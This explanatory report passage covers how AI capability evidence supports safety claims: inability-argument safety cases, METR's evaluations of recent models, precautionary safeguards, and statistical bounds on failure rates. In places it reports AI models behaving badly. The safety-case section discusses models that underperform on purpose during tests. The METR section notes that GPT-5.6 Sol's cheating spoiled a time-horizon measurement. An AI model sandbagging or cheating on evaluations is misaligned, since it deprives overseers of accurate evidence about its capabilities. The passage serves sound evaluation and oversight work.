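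Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six fields to find out what jobs require. Each employee chose the five most important of 18 work activities and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it required most. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its estimated capability levels, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. The order of the other four systems occasionally varied. For example, GPT-4o mini ranked highest among them for building rapport.

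This result weakens the case for replacing rankings with profiles, because ranking the systems by a single number would have produced the same winner every time. Employees gave most of their points to the same few capabilities whatever the activity, so the weighted averages could not differ much. They also rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work demanded. Planning could be equally important for a staff rota and a hospital merger, but a system might be able to plan only the rota. Prunty and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a guide to what to try first, not as probabilities of success.

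In the profiles, research, administration and data analysis were the most promising activities to try, because they were both important to employees and well suited to the systems. Nobody has yet checked these suggestions against results at work. The tests also used models without a scaffold, and a scaffold that tracks unseen objects could make up for a model's poor object permanence.

### Two systems with the same label

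Imagine a town council is considering two systems that count as general-purpose under EU law and have the same score on Epoch's index. The council tries each on 100 cases of three jobs and counts the acceptable results.

| Job | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering residents' letters | 96 | 78 |
| Summarising objections to building plans | 92 | 80 |
| Finding errors in site drawings | 52 | 82 |
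| Average | 80 | 80 |

The council should prefer A for the letters and summaries and B for the drawings, and neither the label nor the average helps it make that choice.

Now suppose the council wants to translate leaflets into Polish, which it has not tried with either system. Here the label is useful. If general systems have usually translated leaflets well, the council has a reason to test A and B before it tests a program built for reading number plates. It can even give the label a weight. Say that other systems with the label succeeded on 80% of leaflets on average, and that their success rates typically varied by about 12 points around that figure. In a standard statistical model, knowing the label is then worth about as much as ten test cases with eight successes, and the council's best estimate for a new system is

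(8 + successes) / (10 + cases)

The estimated success rate is 80% before any test. It falls to 65% if the system translates only five of ten leaflets acceptably, and to 53% if it translates 50 of 100 acceptably. A label counts for fewer test cases when the systems that share it differ more from one another.

The same reasoning applies to "specialised". Suppose a vendor offers a program for translating legal contracts, and similar programs have translated only 20% of leaflets correctly on average, with the same spread. If this one translates 90 leaflets out of 100 correctly, the council should expect it to get about 84% of future leaflets right, and should choose it over a general system that got 50 out of 100 right.

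## What capability evidence can do for a safety claim

The town council can correct a clumsy Polish leaflet after a resident complains. The harm is much harder to undo when a system helps someone attack a power grid, or when a patient acts on its bad advice, so people want evidence that such a system is safe before anyone uses it. "Safe" can mean too weak to cause a certain harm. To support that claim, a developer needs an upper bound on what the system can do, even with the user who is best at getting results from it. "Safe" can also mean reliable enough for a certain job. To support that claim, a hospital needs a lower bound on how often the system succeeds with its ordinary staff and patients.

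A testing error that is harmless for one of these claims can be dangerous for the other. Suppose poor instructions cause a system to succeed at 40% of tasks when it could have managed 70%. The hospital will be too cautious, but the developer may release a dangerous system, believing it is weak. If leaked answers inflate the score instead, the hospital will trust the system too much.

### The inability argument

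A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries have long used them. In 2024 two groups of researchers described how an AI developer could build one on the claim that its system cannot do what a harm would require. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave the general form, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied it to hacking. They divide the reasoning differently, but both versions come down to five premises:

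1. Causing the harm requires a certain capability.
2. The test tasks are no harder than causing the harm.
3. The testers got as much out of the system as someone misusing it could.
4. The system failed the tasks.
5. Nothing relevant will change before the next test.

If all five are true, the system cannot cause the harm before the next test, even without safeguards. In Goemans and colleagues' example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more capable kind of attacker.

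Developers cannot test for every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues tell them to start with the easiest ones that would do unacceptable harm. A system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But a developer may not know about an easy attack, because governments keep some methods secret and a system could suggest an entirely new one. National security agencies can check whether the developer's list is missing any secret methods. The argument from inability still covers only attacks that somebody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release for new kinds.

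The test tasks in Goemans and colleagues' example are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. If the exercises are harder than a real attack, a system that fails them could still carry out a real attack, and a developer eager to release a product may be tempted to choose tasks its system does badly on. Testers can check the difficulty by giving the same exercises to people at each skill level, and outside experts can review the selection. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers who try the exercises may be less motivated than real attackers.

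How hard testers need to try depends on who might misuse the system. For a novice, sensible prompts may be enough. For a hostile state, testers need to use the best available tools and scaffolds and train the model further on worked examples of the tasks. Clymer and colleagues prefer worked examples to reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successes that the model already achieves by chance. Training on worked examples can also expose a model that underperforms on purpose. However, testers may still underestimate what the model can do, because a state may have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training material than anything the testers have, or because the examples may teach a method that doesn't suit the model.

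Clymer and colleagues address such doubts with a margin of safety, which testers establish by also giving the system easier versions of the tasks. If the system can manage only a very easy version, somewhat better training is unlikely to make it capable of a real attack.

A run of failures can also be bad luck, and an attacker who can try thousands of times may get the rare success that the testers missed. To reduce this risk, testers can make more attempts or test the steps of an attack separately. A system that never completes a necessary early step is much less likely to complete the whole attack by luck.

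A system can become more capable after its safety test. Asking existing models to reason step by step raised their performance substantially, and a better scaffold could do the same for a model that has already passed. A developer that controls the model can retest it and withdraw it if necessary. Nobody can recall published weights, so the safety margin for an open model has to cover years of improvements by other people.

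These doubts add up. If a developer is 90% confident in each premise, given that the ones before it are true, its confidence that all five hold is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

This does not imply a 41% chance of disaster, because a system can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is faulty. But the developer would need about 98% confidence in each premise to have 90% confidence in the whole argument. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities.

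The inability argument was very strong for GPT-2, a 2019 model that was far from being able to cause a catastrophe. That gap shrinks as models improve, and Clymer and colleagues expected the argument to fail for systems that could automate half of all cognitive tasks, since those would probably have some dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that developers would rely on inability at first and later have to argue that their systems would not use dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

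### When the tests give no upper bound

In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not find an upper bound and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on leading projects lasting several weeks.

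The test did give some direct evidence of weakness. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR also relied on the trend. Its results and a small amount of information from Anthropic were consistent with a model about as far ahead of its predecessors as the trend predicted. For the inability argument, METR had no general failure to report, so it instead used a prediction that the model would fail at harder work.

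Such predictions have a poor recent record. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast based on METR's time horizons. Its median prediction was a best 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The work-week tasks reported in November suggest a horizon of around 40 hours.

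The trend has also changed. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic.

Predicting only one model ahead is safer. If a new model arrives three months after the last one, its time horizon would be 35% longer if horizons double every seven months, and 78% longer if they double every 3.6 months. A prediction based on the slower trend would be about a quarter too low if the faster one holds. That error hardly matters if automating research takes a model many times more capable than the last one, but it could matter a lot if the last model was already close to doing so. METR's time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours, so METR cannot use them to tell how close it was. METR's judgment of Mythos 5 was reasonable, but the same inference becomes weaker each time a tester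 applies it to a new model without having measured the last one.

METR relied more on comparison with existing models for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had spoiled the time-horizon measurement. It concluded that Sol was below the Critical level for AI self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend did not place Sol significantly ahead of the best existing models. If those models cannot fully automate AI research, a model that is only slightly better probably can't either.

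This is a sensible inference, and undetected cheating would not necessarily undermine it, because cheating inflates benchmark scores and so usually makes a model look more capable than it is. The bigger danger is that the scores are too low because nobody tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance, or that OpenAI left out an important result. Outsiders can reduce this danger by asking specific questions. In 2025, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its own measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. But METR warns that its evaluation of Sol is not formal oversight that the public can rely on.

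METR's evaluations of later Claude models also depended heavily on the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit the summaries of both evaluations, though METR approved the final text.

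### A true conclusion with too little evidence

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if this had been the only evidence.

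METR changed its view because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This evidence supports the conclusion, but it appeared after the model's release, so Anthropic could not have used it to justify the release.

By August the dispute had moved closer to the threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning they were now so easy that they no longer distinguished strong models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher value as plausible.

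The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

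METR's later estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate does not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A claim that a company has stayed below a threshold requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below it too, and here the upper end was 2.8. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### Safeguards for a capability that may not exist

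A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability can apply safeguards as if the system had it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons, without having established that the model needed them. Under this precautionary approach, the developer can release the system without proving that it lacks the capability, but must protect it.

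Safeguards can be worthwhile even if the system is unlikely to have the capability they guard against. Suppose they cost $1 million in lost business and inconvenience, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the system had that capability. They are worth having if the chance of that harm without them is above 0.1%. To justify leaving them out, the developer would need to be more than 99.9% sure the harm would not occur, and few capability tests can support that much confidence.

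OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. That wording describes a decision about safeguards, so it isn't proof that the models have reached the High level of capability. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can hinder legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

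A developer that takes precautions at one capability level still has to show that its models are below the next. To show that the models are below Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI cites tests in which Sol and the smaller Terra found vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves. This is another inability argument, but it concerns a more dangerous capability and has a smaller margin.

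### What a clean record proves

Evidence of reliability usually starts with a count of failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *f* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

To find a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for *f*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

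*f* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be less than 5%.

The Ontario law firm wants to show that at least 98 of every 100 memos are sound. By this rule, about 150 memos in a row without a defect would be enough. But a process with a 1% defect rate would produce such a run only 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test even though it is good enough. The firm could instead check more memos and allow an occasional defect. If it finds one, it needs 236 memos in total to support the same claim.

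The rule also requires that the trials resemble real use and that someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half the defects, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Three hundred memos for one client on one type of contract may be closer to a few trials than to 300.

Applied to an inability argument, the same calculation is worrying. A system that fails all of *n* attempts at an attack could still have a success rate of almost 3/*n*. An attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did would then have a chance of at least one success of up to

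1 − (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* ≈ 95%

To keep that chance below 5%, testers would need a clean record of about 60 trials for every attempt the attacker can make. This is rarely practical, so a margin of safety on easier tasks matters a great deal.

For rare and serious failures, even a reliability claim can take an enormous amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation considered how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, who in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths at all, the distance is

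3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred during that time, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even if nobody had died in those miles, they would show only that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they give useful results sooner, but using them to predict deaths requires evidence that the two rise and fall together. Adding up the miles also assumes that software changes did not make the cars more dangerous.

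AI developers can estimate how often rare failures occur by testing models on ordinary conversations. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had software grade the new replies. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a random sample of 300 replies would contain no violations about 97% of the time, but a billion replies would contain about 86,000.

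When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with real use, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method leaves out conversations that include images or come from users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. It also replaces only one reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model or what an agent would do over a long run. OpenAI separately tests the model on prompts chosen because existing models handled them badly. Those results help find weaknesses, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

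### Claims with declared limits

Other industries make reliability claims manageable by limiting them. Makers of driverless cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is built to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. A car that leaves them has to stop safely or hand over to a driver. The manufacturer needs evidence only for those conditions, but it has to compare the car with human drivers in the same conditions. If those drivers cause one death per 200 million miles, the car needs to drive about 600 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to show that it is as safe.

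The maker of a medical device declares its intended use, including the condition it is for and the patients it is meant to help, and regulators judge the evidence against that declaration. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss a 2016 study of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The software agreed closely with eye specialists, and the disease has visible signs, which together give good reason to think the software measures what it is supposed to. The study supports using it to detect disease serious enough for a referral, but does not establish that it can guide treatment or that it works in a clinic with worse photographs or different patients.

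General-purpose AI is harder to keep within such limits. A car can detect heavy rain, but someone using a chatbot to write letters can ask about chest pain in the next message. Mukundan and colleagues therefore want the limits built into the software and staff procedures, because a warning in technical documents may have little effect. Even then, declared limits help mainly with reliability. Someone planning an attack has no reason to respect a product's intended use, so a claim that a system can't do something has to cover everything a misuser might try.

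Mukundan and colleagues propose a "validity case" for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. The institution using the system, such as a hospital or employer, states the claim behind each decision and explains what the evidence measures, what could undermine it, why it applies to the people concerned and how much reliance it justifies. It also says who will answer a challenge and which changes require a new assessment. The developer supplies general evidence about the system, but the institution has to show that the system works in its own setting. An assessor then reaches one of four findings.

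| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | An employer infers that applicants lack diligence because software predicts that they will leave within a year |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is insufficient | Gather evidence, narrow the use or wait | The employer predicts when applicants will leave, but tested the software only on people it had hired |
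| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with enforced limits and monitoring | A chatbot drafts messages to patients, and a clinician reviews each one |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | A clinic says a chatbot helps patients identify their condition, but a trial finds that they do worse with it |

Mukundan and colleagues set no universal standard of accuracy, because a tolerable error rate depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can reverse it. This is sensible, but it leaves so much to the assessor that two assessors could reach different findings from the same evidence. An institution could also fill in the form without improving any decision. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge both risks and want researchers to test whether assessors agree, whether people can get wrong decisions corrected, and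 whether decisions improve compared with existing oversight.
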